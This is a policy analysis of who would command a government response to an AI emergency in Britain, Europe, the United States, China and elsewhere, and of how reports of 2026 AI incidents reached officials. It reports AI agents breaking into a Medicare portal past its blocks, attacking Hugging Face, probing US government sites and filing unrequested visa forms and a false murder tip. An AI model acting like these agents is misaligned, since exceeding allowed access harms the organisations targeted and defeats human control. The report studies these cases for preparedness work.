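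The plan is less helpful from here because it assumes that one department will handle both the cause of a crisis and its main damage. This blackout is caused by an AI model, which is a matter for the Cabinet Office, but the damage is a loss of electricity. Under the rule for unclear cases, the Cabinet Office leads until the prime minister chooses a department. The Amber Book treats such cases as rare. Its example is a fuel shortage that turns into public disorder, where one problem replaces another, whereas the blackout would present both problems at once.

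The energy department looks like the better choice to lead while the power is out, because it knows the network and the companies that run it. The Cabinet Office could take over once power is restored, if the same AI model is still running in banks and hospitals. British rules already allow such a handover. After a serious flood, for instance, the environment department leads the response and the local government department leads the recovery.

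Choosing the officials raises a similar problem. Departments are supposed to identify in advance who would act as Crisis Senior Responsible Owner for each of their risks. If no department regards an AI emergency as its own, there may be nobody assigned to it. The Cabinet Secretary, Britain's most senior civil servant, then fills the role until someone better qualified takes over, so the person holding it in the first hours could have no particular knowledge of AI.

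It is also not settled who would chair the committee. Narayan could do so as a Cabinet Office minister, and he would probably know the subject best. But he is a minister of state, a rank below secretary of state, and the Act does not let ministers of that rank make emergency regulations. He might also find it awkward to chair neutrally while his officials defended their AI policy. For an incident on this scale, the prime minister or another senior minister would be a more natural choice.

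COBR can get technical advice from the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which the government's chief scientific adviser usually chairs. The AI Security Institute would be an obvious source of members in an AI incident. The chief scientific adviser can also call a precautionary SAGE meeting before ministers have met, and did so in 2024 over bird flu in American livestock. A precautionary meeting would suit a slower AI incident, such as a developer's warning that one of its models had started evading safety tests.

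The Amber Book gives an indicative timetable for the second day of a crisis onward. Departments send in their reports an hour after the response team's first meeting, officials meet two hours later, and ministers meet seven hours after the day began. Ministers can meet around the clock at the start of a crisis if they need to. But the standard timetable suits a flood better than an AI agent that acts minute by minute, and someone below COBR would have to take most of the technical decisions.

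COBR might also agree on a measure that nobody can readily enforce. Parallel Parliament (2026) records the Labour MP Alex Sobel saying in a debate on 2 June that Britain had "no big red button" to shut down a dangerous data centre. Emergency regulations might allow a shutdown, but a minister would first have to make them.

### AI in the 2026 resilience reviews

*The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), the Cabinet Office's progress report on its plans for emergencies, says little about AI. It puts AI among longer-term challenges and describes overlapping risks to the economy, jobs and social trust. Its most specific example is realistic fake video and images that spread false news. It promises to "continue to explore" the challenges. The crises it lists for which COBR supported a response over the previous year include heatwaves, storms, terrorist attacks and a hantavirus outbreak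 on a ship, but no AI incident.

For AI's longer-term challenges, the Cabinet Office refers readers to a separate analysis of chronic risks, meaning pressures that wear a country down gradually. This classification matters in practice because the government deliberately assigns no lead department to chronic risks, which cut across many ministries. That makes sense for AI's effect on jobs but would make much less sense for an AI agent in a power network. The report does not explain when AI would stop being a chronic risk and become an acute one.

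An AI incident might instead fall under a risk that already has an owner. The public National Risk Register, which the government updated alongside the report, covers failures of digital systems, disruption to data infrastructure and cyberattacks on critical services. Planning for those risks would help in the blackout, since hospitals need generators whatever the cause, but it would help less in deciding whether to switch off a model that other hospitals depend on.

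The review of the Civil Contingencies Act could matter more in the long run. The Cabinet Office asked for views between July and October 2026, in *Civil Contingencies Act 2004 Post-Implementation Review 2027* (2026), and expects to report in March 2027. The review's three priorities are local resilience, the role of mayors, and whether to bring central government's own arrangements under the Act. AI is not a priority, but the third could still affect it. The Act now places planning duties on local services, while COBR and the lead departments follow guidance. If Parliament extended those duties to ministries, failing to prepare for a known risk could become a breach of the law.

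The Cabinet Office also asks whether more organisations should have duties under the Act. Utilities and transport companies already have to cooperate with the emergency services and share information. Parliament could extend these duties to large AI developers or data centre operators. This would give officials a contact inside the company before an incident, but no right to stop a model.

### What covid did to the model

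Covid was the longest test COBR has faced. Health Secretary Matt Hancock chaired the first meetings on the virus, beginning on 24 January 2020, and Prime Minister Boris Johnson first chaired one on 2 March. Johnson's colleagues replied to critics that the responsible secretary of state often chairs COBR, which was true then and still is under the current rules. But leaving the health secretary in charge probably made it easier to keep treating covid as a health problem when it was about to affect schools, borders and the whole economy.

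The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, led by the former judge Heather Hallett, published its findings on these decisions in November 2025. It called February 2020 a lost month and concluded that Johnson should have recognised sooner that the emergency needed his leadership as prime minister. It found a toxic and chaotic culture at the centre of government, in which ministers outside a small group often had little say. It estimated from modelling that a lockdown one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England in the first wave. That figure depends on assumptions about how people would have behaved, but it is not the only basis for the inquiry's criticism of the delay.

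COBR was also a poor fit for an emergency that lasted two years, because it exists to settle urgent questions and its membership changes with the agenda. In March 2020 the government added four ministerial groups, for health, public services, the economy and international matters, and within three months replaced them with two cabinet committees. Johnson chaired Covid-S, which set strategy, and Michael Gove chaired Covid-O, which turned that strategy into detailed decisions and checked that departments carried them out. The Amber Book now makes a strategy committee and an operations committee the usual plan for a long crisis affecting the whole country, with COBR in reserve in case the situation suddenly worsens.

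Better committees did not guarantee quicker decisions. A new committee can give a hesitant prime minister clearer papers, but the prime minister still has to decide. Covid-S and Covid-O were both running in September 2020, when SAGE advised ministers to consider a short lockdown, but England's second lockdown did not begin until 5 November. The Inquiry criticised this delay too, and thought earlier action might have shortened or avoided the lockdown.

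The Inquiry had gone further on structure in its July 2024 report, which recommended abolishing the lead department model for emergencies that affect the whole system of government and putting the Cabinet Office in charge of preparing for them. The government accepted part of this. The Cabinet Office now leads the response to such emergencies and shares responsibility for planning, but a lead department still owns the risk. The report separately recommended a simpler structure for preparing for these emergencies, and ministers marked that recommendation as closed in June 2025, in the *Module 1 Implementation Update UKG UK COVID 19 Inquiry Response*. The Inquiry's 2025 findings led to more recommendations, and the government's reply addresses decision-making structures, cover for key individuals and the use of taskforces.

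The weakness that covid exposed partly remains, because a prime minister may take charge of the gravest emergencies but does not have to do so at any particular point. An AI incident that began with ambiguous test results from a developer could spend its first month, as covid did, under a single minister who had neither the authority nor the inclination to disrupt the rest of government.

### Denmark, India and the EU Council

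Denmark has four tiers of crisis bodies. The prime minister chairs the Security Committee, where the most senior ministers make decisions. A committee of top officials prepares its work, a crisis preparedness group coordinates the ministries, and the National Operational Staff, led by the national police, brings together the agencies that run the response. Every authority keeps its everyday responsibilities during a crisis, so Denmark shares Britain's difficulty with risks that no ministry is clearly responsible for. But Denmark's crisis bodies are more fixed than Britain's, so officials need to spend less time working out who should attend.

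A Danish case also shows the risk of ministers agreeing on a measure before checking the law. In November 2020 Prime Minister Mette Frederiksen announced the killing of every mink in the country, more than 15 million animals, because a mutated form of covid had spread on mink farms. A separate committee of senior ministers had approved the plan. The law at the time covered only infected farms and those nearby, and an official commission later found the order unlawful. By then most of the animals were dead. A government would make the same mistake if it told every hospital to stop using an AI model when it had power over only some of them.

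The Cabinet Secretary, India's most senior civil servant, chairs the National Crisis Management Committee, which a 2025 amendment to the Disaster Management Act gave a basis in statute. The committee can meet without waiting for ministers and can commit the top officials of several ministries at once. However, if two ministers disagree about cutting off an AI service, the Cabinet Secretary will have to take the dispute to the prime minister. Different bodies issued India's covid lockdown on 24 March 2020. The National Disaster Management Authority, under Prime Minister Narendra Modi, told ministries to act, and the top civil servant in the home ministry signed the binding order as chair of another committee.

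The Council of the European Union, where national governments meet, has to coordinate states it has no authority over. Under its Integrated Political Crisis Response (IPCR), the country holding the Council's rotating presidency can bring together the governments concerned, EU institutions and outside experts. The presidency can activate the IPCR only to share information, or activate it fully and hold regular meetings to prepare joint decisions. The European Commission and the EU's diplomatic service supply a shared account of events.

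Croatia, which held the presidency when covid arrived, activated the IPCR for information sharing on 28 January 2020 and fully on 2 March, the day Johnson first chaired COBR on the virus. That week France requisitioned its stocks of protective masks and Germany banned most mask exports, while Italy was pleading for supplies. The IPCR could give all three governments the same figures and a place to argue, but it had no power to release masks. If an AI agent on servers in one member state were cutting off electricity in another, the presidency could bring both governments into a meeting that day, but only the state hosting the servers could order them disconnected.

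## Coordinating bodies under a president or a party leadership: the United States and China

In the United States and China, the bodies that coordinate an emergency draw their authority from the president or the Communist Party leadership, whereas COBR draws its authority from ministers who share responsibility for what they agree. A leader can create or abolish such a body in a day, and its influence depends largely on how much the leader backs its chair. In the United States, at least, the president's backing cannot give a task force legal powers that Congress never granted.

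### The American system for cyber incidents

The United States has a detailed system for responding to serious cyberattacks, and officials would probably use it if an AI agent broke into computers or disrupted a power grid. President Barack Obama set it up in July 2016 through Presidential Policy Directive 41 (PPD-41). The directive defines a cyber incident by the danger to computers, networks and the equipment they control. It does not require a human attacker, so a blackout caused by an AI agent would count. A chatbot helping someone make a biological weapon probably would not count, because that could happen without harm to any computer.

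Officials grade incidents from 0 to 5. A level 3 incident is likely to have a demonstrable impact on public safety, national security, the economy, foreign relations, civil liberties or public confidence. At level 4, the likely impact is "significant". Level 5 is an imminent threat to large-scale infrastructure services, the stability of the national government or American lives. Under the directive, incidents at level 3 or above are classed as significant, and agencies coordinate more closely on them. The scale has no figures for deaths or losses, so officials could reasonably disagree about whether a city without power for an evening is a 3 or a 4.

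PPD-41 gives each main task to a different agency. The FBI leads the threat response, gathering evidence and pursuing whoever is responsible. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has inherited the asset response, helping victims protect their systems and looking for others with the same weakness. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence provides intelligence support, such as assessing whether a foreign state is involved. An affected private company remains in charge of its own recovery.

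For a significant incident, these agencies form a Unified Coordination Group. It forms when a committee of the National Security Council, which advises the president, orders it or when two of the agencies concerned request it. The group shares information and agrees on priorities, and it can bring in the affected company. But it gains no new legal powers, and each agency keeps control of its own people and equipment unless its head agrees otherwise.

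The response to the SolarWinds hack in December 2020 shows how this works. Intruders, whom the US government later linked to Russian intelligence, had hidden malicious code in an update to widely used network software. On 13 December, CISA ordered federal civilian agencies to disconnect the software, and the coordination group was at work within days. A separate law lets CISA give those agencies orders in an emergency, but it could only advise the thousands of companies that had installed the same update.

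An AI incident would fit this division of labour less well. If an AI agent had caused the blackout without anyone intending it, the FBI would have nobody to pursue. CISA would help the network operator, which is the victim. The AI developer is neither the attacker nor, in the usual sense, a victim, and PPD-41 does not assign anyone the job of getting it to stop its model. The FBI would probably question the company because it holds the evidence, while the White House decided whether the model should be stopped.

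PPD-41 still appears to be in force. It has no expiry date, and a presidential directive normally lasts until a president withdraws or replaces it. Donald Trump's first administration used it for SolarWinds, and Joe Biden's used it again in 2024, after Chinese hackers entered American telephone networks. The tasks in the directive are still assigned, but some of the bodies responsible have fewer staff to do them. CISA lost about a third of its staff in 2025. In August of that year Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, announced that she would fold the centre responsible for intelligence support into other parts of her office.

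Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 tried to fit AI into this system rather than create a new one. It asked the Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST, to work with industry so that incident response teams have standards and equipment suited to AI. It told CISA to revise the playbooks that federal agencies follow after a cyberattack, so that an agency's head of information security would consult its chief AI officer. It also proposed a centre where companies and government could share warnings about AI-related threats to infrastructure. These are sensible preparations, but the playbooks are for federal agencies, and the plan did not name anyone to lead the response if a private company's model caused an emergency.

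### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer protection law; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to the Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

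Reports of the wider membership differ. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, which draws on press accounts of the charter, lists Vice-President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as members, with the investor David Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice as outside participants. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) names Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Notizie.it's *Super Intelligence Force*, an Italian report, adds Wiles herself and representatives of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the health department. The lists may all be partial. The differences hardly matter for a policy review, but if an AI model started corrupting bank payments, it would help to know whether the Treasury was represented.

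The force is meant to coordinate federal work on AI and recommend what the government should do about its risks. STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) describes a review of how breaches, hacks and other AI incidents are currently reported to agencies, and of how the government could respond better with its existing legal powers. UA.News' *Trump announces US Super Intelligence Force* reports that the charter also raises the possibility of automated alerts and a law requiring AI laboratories to notify the government.

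The force's report is due after 120 days. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) and *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) report that this period began when the force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October. That would make the deadline 12 February 2027, though counting from Trump's announcement gives 1 February. Notizie.it reports that Wiles will then decide whether to extend the mandate or give the work to another body, but this needs better confirmation. The force could therefore be closing down if an emergency occurred in the spring.

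Much of the force's early work has concerned reporting. At the October meeting, Michael took on the design of a system for laboratories to warn the government of breaches and other problems. The next day, NIST, the NSA and CISA published voluntary practices for handling incidents during model training, as Hoefer notes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026). The force met again on 12 November, when Michael described progress on national reporting standards. According to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, members also considered how to encourage banks, energy companies and other critical services to disclose attacks without fear of legal consequences.

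The force also commissioned a study from the president's science advisers on cyber and infrastructure risks, biological and other dual-use risks, and what the force called "model control and accountability" in its announcement. Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, are in charge of following up the voluntary accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September. In early December the companies promised to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and they want an independent oversight committee to meet by 31 January, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). These measures are useful preparation, but they do not settle who would take charge during a blackout.

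### Can the force order anything?

In October the force issued what seemed to be an order, announcing that AI companies must report incidents and repair any harm. The announcement followed Anthropic's disclosure that a test model had submitted visa applications to the State Department. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) first reported the story in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. The force called reporting a national security obligation and denied that it was voluntary, but its statement contained no penalties or means of enforcement, according to Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*.

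That statement was a demand with no law behind it. The force has no statutory authority, as Stan pointed out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (2026). Clayton's remarks on 17 October support this reading. According to MeriTalk (2026), he cited the Anthropic case as a reason the force was considering mandatory reporting, which suggests that no such duty existed yet. Participants in the meeting two days earlier had not discussed any new laws or rules.

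A company might comply anyway. Clayton told the same interviewer that officials had "immediately told Anthropic" to help the affected organisations and to stop it happening again. Anthropic told the task force that the activity had stopped. AI developers want government contracts and friendly regulation, and they saw in February how Hegseth treated a company that refused the Pentagon's terms. In an emergency, a call from the president's task force might well get a model switched off faster than a legal order would. Such a call would be less reliable with a foreign company, or with an American one whose lawyers feared that customers would sue over the interruption.

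The force's leaders also have powers through their ordinary jobs. The FTC can compel companies to hand over information, and the Pentagon decides what it buys. Each agency must still act under its own law, so Clayton could not use the FTC's power by asking Ferguson at a meeting. The force itself can coordinate but has neither legal power over companies nor operational command, and CNA calls it simply a group of advisers.

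The Justice Department has set up its own Super Intelligence Task Force. Attorney General Todd Blanche presented it as a partner for Clayton, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). According to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), it coordinates civil and criminal cases involving AI and is the department's main point of contact with Clayton's force. Prosecutors can compel evidence and bring charges, which gives the government more leverage over someone who misused a model. They would be slower to help with an agent that nobody had told to do harm.

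Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, complained that the force lacked a lasting strategy authorised by Congress. She is right about the law, because a president can immediately order agencies to cooperate, but only Congress can create a general duty for companies that survives a change of president. The more immediate weakness is that the force, according to press accounts of its charter, reviews and recommends but has no stated role in a live incident. If an AI agent cut off power in Texas, the only named roles would still be those in PPD-41. Clayton's force and the National Security Council could both claim to speak for the president, and Trump or Wiles would have to choose between them.

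### Putting the intelligence director in charge

Clayton's appointment gave the head of the intelligence agencies a leading role in domestic technology and economic policy, as DiMolfetta noted in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (2026). This arrangement is useful because decisions in the first hours of an AI incident may depend on whether a foreign government is behind it, and the director can ask the NSA and the CIA. He also has regular access to the president.

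Trump may have chosen Clayton for his background as much as for his office. Clayton is a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial markets regulator, and a former federal prosecutor in New York. He has suggested the risk-management models of the SEC and the Federal Reserve as examples for AI. Someone with this background knows how to get information from reluctant companies, although his present job does not give him the powers he used to do so.

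A Director of National Intelligence would have difficulty coordinating the response to many AI incidents because they would be domestic. The Director cannot take charge of the FBI's criminal investigations or order a company to disconnect a server, and privacy rules limit what intelligence agencies can collect about Americans. Companies may hesitate to give the Director customers' records, especially those of customers abroad. Secrecy can also be a problem, because hospitals and network operators need a plain warning that they can pass on to technicians without security clearances, and intelligence agencies often take time to approve one.

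The appointment also blurs a useful distinction in PPD-41, under which the director's office provides intelligence while other agencies investigate and repair. Clayton now supervises the assessment of what happened and leads the group advising on how to respond. He has said publicly that developers are responsible if their products hack someone. He may well be right, but an analyst with evidence that a foreign intruder had tampered with the model would have to report to him a finding that complicates his public position.

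Clayton also needs technical advice from outside the intelligence agencies. The natural source is the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models, now called CAISI. It has no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The White House recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Critics fear that politics could influence the centre's findings, while supporters hope the change will bring it more attention and money. The closer link would probably help in an emergency, provided the centre's engineers can still tell the White House that a company's explanation is wrong.

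### How AI entered Chinese emergency planning

In China, the Party leadership took up AI as a safety problem before the emergency planners did. In July 2024 the Party's Central Committee called for a system to supervise AI safety. In February 2025 the Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a revised national plan for all kinds of emergencies, which names AI security alongside dangers such as epidemics and cyberattacks. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told a study session of the Politburo, the Party's inner leadership, that AI required technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

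The general plan leaves the details to specialised plans. The closest fit for a runaway AI agent is the 2017 national cybersecurity plan, which the Party's cyberspace office issued years before anyone used such agents. Its provisions do not depend on who or what caused an incident, so officials could apply it to an AI system fairly easily.

In September 2025, TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, issued more specific advice in an emergency response guide for generative AI. The guide helps companies classify incidents by type and severity, and covers the whole process from preparation and monitoring to the review afterwards. A shared scale could help a company and a regulator avoid arguing about severity in the first hour. But the guide is a recommendation for companies that offer services such as chatbots. It does not appoint a government commander or focus on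 cases such as an AI agent controlling substations.

### Who commands at each level in China

Chinese emergency plans generally use four levels: ordinary, relatively serious, serious and extremely serious. In principle, the county directs the response to an ordinary emergency, the city to a relatively serious one, and the province to one at either of the top two levels. Command moves up if an emergency crosses a jurisdiction's boundary or is more than its authorities can handle, and the central leadership can take over what a province cannot manage. Under the plans, the local Party committee and the local government are jointly responsible at each level.

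The cybersecurity plan is more centralized. For an extremely serious incident, Beijing sets up a national headquarters with unified command over the response. The affected provinces and ministries decide how to respond to a serious incident, and they handle less serious ones under their own plans. Reporting rules that took effect in November 2025 set numerical thresholds for the levels. For example, a cyber incident is extremely serious if it disrupts power, water or travel for more than 10 million people.

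A blackout is easier to grade with a number like that than with the American wording. The number is less useful for an AI agent that has copied itself onto hundreds of servers but done nothing else so far, because it would not yet have affected anyone. Officials would have to use their judgement to grade the threat, as American officials do.

Fixed levels do not always produce a single commander, either. China has had a separate national plan for large blackouts since 2015, under which the province directs the response on the ground and the National Energy Administration coordinates for the central government. If an AI agent cut off power to a large province, the response could involve both the provincial leadership under the blackout plan and a national headquarters under the cybersecurity plan. The province would want to restore power, while the headquarters might want to isolate the agent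 first, much like the dispute between British departments.

By law, China's State Council, under the premier, decides how to respond to extremely serious emergencies and runs the ministries that do the work. Unlike a British cabinet, however, it works under a Party leadership that sets the direction and has the last word. Xi Jinping is president, but that office is largely ceremonial. His authority comes from leading the Party and commanding the armed forces through the Party's military commission.

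The cyberspace office serves a Party commission that Xi chairs and, under the name Cyberspace Administration of China, is also a government regulator. The same officials can coordinate ministries for the Party and give orders to companies under state law. In July 2021 the regulator told app stores to remove Didi, the country's largest ride-hailing service, and they did. Clayton's force has nothing similar. To deal with servers abroad, Xi would still need something like the new channel with Washington.

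### Before the incident or during it

On paper, China assigns command before an incident, so an official who knows the severity level can usually look up who is in charge. The United States assigns tasks instead, so an official can look up who investigates and who helps the victim, but no one in the coordination group commands the others. The American gap is wider for AI incidents because the government has not publicly said whether Clayton's force would have any part in the response.

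In China, who takes command in practice depends on the response level someone chooses during the incident, and that person may have reasons to delay. When record rain hit Zhengzhou in July 2021, the weather service issued its first red warning on the evening of the 19th. Everyone knew who was in command, but the city did not activate its top level of response until the following afternoon, as the water was reaching the underground railway. The floods left 380 people dead or missing in Zhengzhou, and central government investigators later found that the city's leaders had acted far too late and had concealed deaths. A Chinese city that had promoted a local AI company might be just as slow to report a disaster caused by the company's model.

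Leaders in both countries will rearrange command in a large enough emergency, as they did during Covid. Wuhan closed its transport links on 23 January 2020, a day before its province declared the top level of response. On 25 January the Party leadership created a new group under Premier Li Keqiang to direct the national effort. Trump set up a White House task force that month under his health secretary and put Vice-President Mike Pence in charge of it in February. The health department ran the federal response, as American plans had set out, until Trump gave that job to the disaster agency in March.

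The original bodies were struggling, so these changes were not necessarily mistakes, but they took weeks. The virus spread slowly enough to allow that, though the delay did serious harm. If an AI agent were disconnecting substations, Trump or Xi would have much less time to find out that the wrong person was in charge. The United States would be more exposed than China, because its officials would still be looking for someone with the power to stop the model.

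## How news of an incident reaches the people who can act

A president or a crisis committee can't act on an incident until someone tells them about it. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The office of Prime Minister Anthony Albanese learned of it on 19 September, 93 days later.

News of an AI incident usually starts with the developer, which has to notice what its system did and then decide to tell someone. An official has to read the message, check it and judge how serious it is before passing it to a minister or a command body. Anyone along the way can delay the news, often for reasons that seem sensible at the time.

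### The Medicare case, link by link

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the Australian case from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November. OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal model without the usual safeguards, to research medical spending. The agent got past the blocks on the Medicare statistics portal and retrieved non-public files early on 19 June in Australia (still 18 June in California, the date most accounts use).

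The first delay was in detection. OpenAI's security team had recorded the intrusion by 12 August, 55 days after it happened, while searching billions of old training and evaluation runs. The company began that search only after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, according to the statement reproduced in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). Without the July attack, detection might have taken much longer. Services Australia does not appear to have noticed anything itself.

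Outsiders sometimes find such incidents too. Researchers at Transluce, an AI security laboratory, announced on 23 September that they had traced misbehaving agents back to at least March, as CNN's *Rogue OpenAI agents targeted three separate US government websites* reports. The agents had tried and failed to break into another Australian health agency's website. But OpenAI had written to Services Australia before Transluce's announcement.

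OpenAI took 29 days to send that message. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), the company had wanted to finish its investigation and then give the Australian agencies a detailed account, but now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The article also cites a report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, in early September and did not mention the case. Telling Marles then would have informed the top of the government immediately.

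OpenAI emailed a public inbox for cybersecurity tips at 2.42 am on 10 September. Staff checked the inbox once a day and read the message at 2.12 pm on Friday 11 September. They began to validate it on Monday and confirmed the flaw on Tuesday 15 September. That evening they told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's digital intelligence agency, and took the portal offline. The flaw had stayed open for 34 days after OpenAI recorded the intrusion.

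Services Australia graded the incident "low" in impact. A briefing for the minister on 18 September reported no evidence that anyone's records or any credentials had been accessed. OpenAI's email had said much the same. Ten days later, OpenAI reported in a fuller account that the model had retrieved credentials as well as internal files. The grade may still have been right, since OpenAI found no sign that the model had opened patient records. But officials had relied partly on the first account from the company whose agent had caused the incident.

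The news then moved up quickly, partly because the minister's staff worried that OpenAI would publish first. The minister's office told Albanese's office on Saturday 19 September. That afternoon one of its staff texted Services Australia to ask whether anyone had involved the national AI Safety Institute, and nobody had. The agency's security chief explained that the agency had focused first on verifying and fixing the flaw. The National Cyber Security Coordinator also heard about the case that day, nine days after the email arrived.

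Those nine days were a small part of the 93 and probably did little harm, because the agent's intrusion was long over. The same delay would be a disaster in a blackout that was still spreading. An inbox that staff check once a day is reasonable for tips from the public, many of which are hoaxes, but too slow for an urgent warning from an AI developer.

### The incidents of 2026 in dates

News of the other 2026 cases also arrived late, for some of the same reasons. The day numbers in the table count from the event, or from its first day if it lasted more than one day.

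| Case | Event | Developer knew | Notice to government | Public disclosure | First to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July (day 9) | Date unclear | 16 July (day 5), by Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which disclosed the attack; OpenAI moved to contain its agents on 20 July |
| OpenAI agent enters the Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August (day 55) | 10 September (day 84) | 24 September (day 98) | Services Australia, which took the portal offline on 15 September (day 89) |
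| OpenAI agents probe US government sites | Summer; exact dates unclear | During the review that followed the July attack | In the weeks before 25 September | 25 September | The affected agencies, which looked for signs of damage |
| Anthropic agents submit 20 visa applications | One in May, 19 in August | Late September | 8 October (38 to 68 days after the August forms) | 9 October | The Super Intelligence Force, which told Anthropic to help those affected |
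| Anthropic agent sends a false murder tip | 18 July | 28 September (day 72) | 7 October (day 81) | 9 October (day 83) | Philadelphia police, who criticised the delay |

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents had probably carried it out. An official who read the announcement that day would have known about an intrusion but could have taken it for an ordinary cyberattack. These dates come from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and Fortune's coverage of it, both from August 2026.

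Sources disagree about when the visa forms were submitted. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026) dates the 19 August forms to 2025. MeriTalk, citing the New York Times, and HuffPost's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* both date all 20 to 2026, and the table uses that year. If PJ Media is right, the State Department did not learn of the first batch for more than 13 months. The practical damage was slight either way, because the department processed none of the forms and the agents did not break into its systems.

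Anthropic found the visa cases in late September, according to TVN24's *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa*, so it took roughly one or two weeks to report them. It did not notice the Philadelphia tip for 72 days, then took nine more to tell the police, whose spam filter had already caught it. Nine days is faster than OpenAI's 29 in the Medicare case, but still slow for anything urgent. In the two cases with exact dates, detection took longer than notification. A law that sets a reporting deadline that runs from a company's discovery of an incident would not shorten the delay before discovery.

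Publishing a flaw before its owner repairs it could help an attacker, which gives companies a reason to delay a public announcement but not a private warning to the owner. *Mô hình AI của Anthropic vượt giới hạn* reports that Anthropic declined to name the government bodies involved to avoid exposing weaknesses in their websites. According to Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email*, OpenAI's disclosure framework, published on 16 September, puts cases that affect other organisations on a "Slow Track".

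The US government sites raise a different difficulty, because people disagreed about what had happened. One agent tried and failed to get into the Education Department's civil rights website. Another used login details it had found online to reach public data from the Census Bureau, and others shared public information from the SEC on a forum. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's systems carried out unexpected activity on US govt websites* reports that OpenAI insisted none of this was a breach. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman and leading legislator on AI, told CNN that it was "another example of a loss of human control". A company that had to report only breaches could have kept such an event quiet.

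### What companies must report, and to whom

As of December 2026, American and European rules on reporting AI incidents give different deadlines and different recipients.

| Rule | Recipient | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | California Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
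| California's November proposal | State government | 48 hours; 24 hours for an imminent catastrophic risk | Recommendation to legislators |
| New York's RAISE Act | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | In force |
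| EU code of practice | As under the Act | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Voluntary |

SB 53 would probably not have applied to the Medicare case. The law treats a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could cause mass casualties (about 50 people or more) or $1 billion in damage. According to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), companies must report only incidents involving deaths, injuries or the "materialization of a catastrophic risk". The statute also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape its controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, but an agent that tricks a government web server does not obviously fit that category either.

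If SB 53 had applied, OpenAI would have had to report by 27 August, 15 days after 12 August and two weeks before its email. Under a 48-hour rule, the deadline would have been 14 August. But OpenAI would have sent the notice to an office in California, and Services Australia would still have depended on someone there to pass it on. The rules in the table mainly inform the authorities that made them, and a victim in another country could wait a long time under any of them.

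California may require broader and faster incident reporting. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom asked state agencies how to make companies report "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including the recent hackings. The report he released on 18 November recommends broader reporting and a power to order an emergency shutdown, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* gives the new deadline for critical incidents as 48 hours, and the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan also reports a 24-hour limit for imminent catastrophic risks. Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, has promised to work quickly with the legislature to put full incident reporting into law.

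New York's 72-hour reporting deadline is less strict than it looks, because it runs from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. A company with a slow or cautious legal department can delay that determination. The EU code's deadlines run from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. Under the code, OpenAI's reporting deadlines for the Hugging Face attack would have started running around 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

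The code does address OpenAI's reason for waiting in the Medicare case. A developer can send a brief first report and add to it as the investigation continues, so an incomplete investigation doesn't justify delaying that report. The five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches also seems to fit the 2026 incidents better than anything in SB 53. But it might not have covered the Australian one, because OpenAI never meant to release the model and the server was outside the EU.

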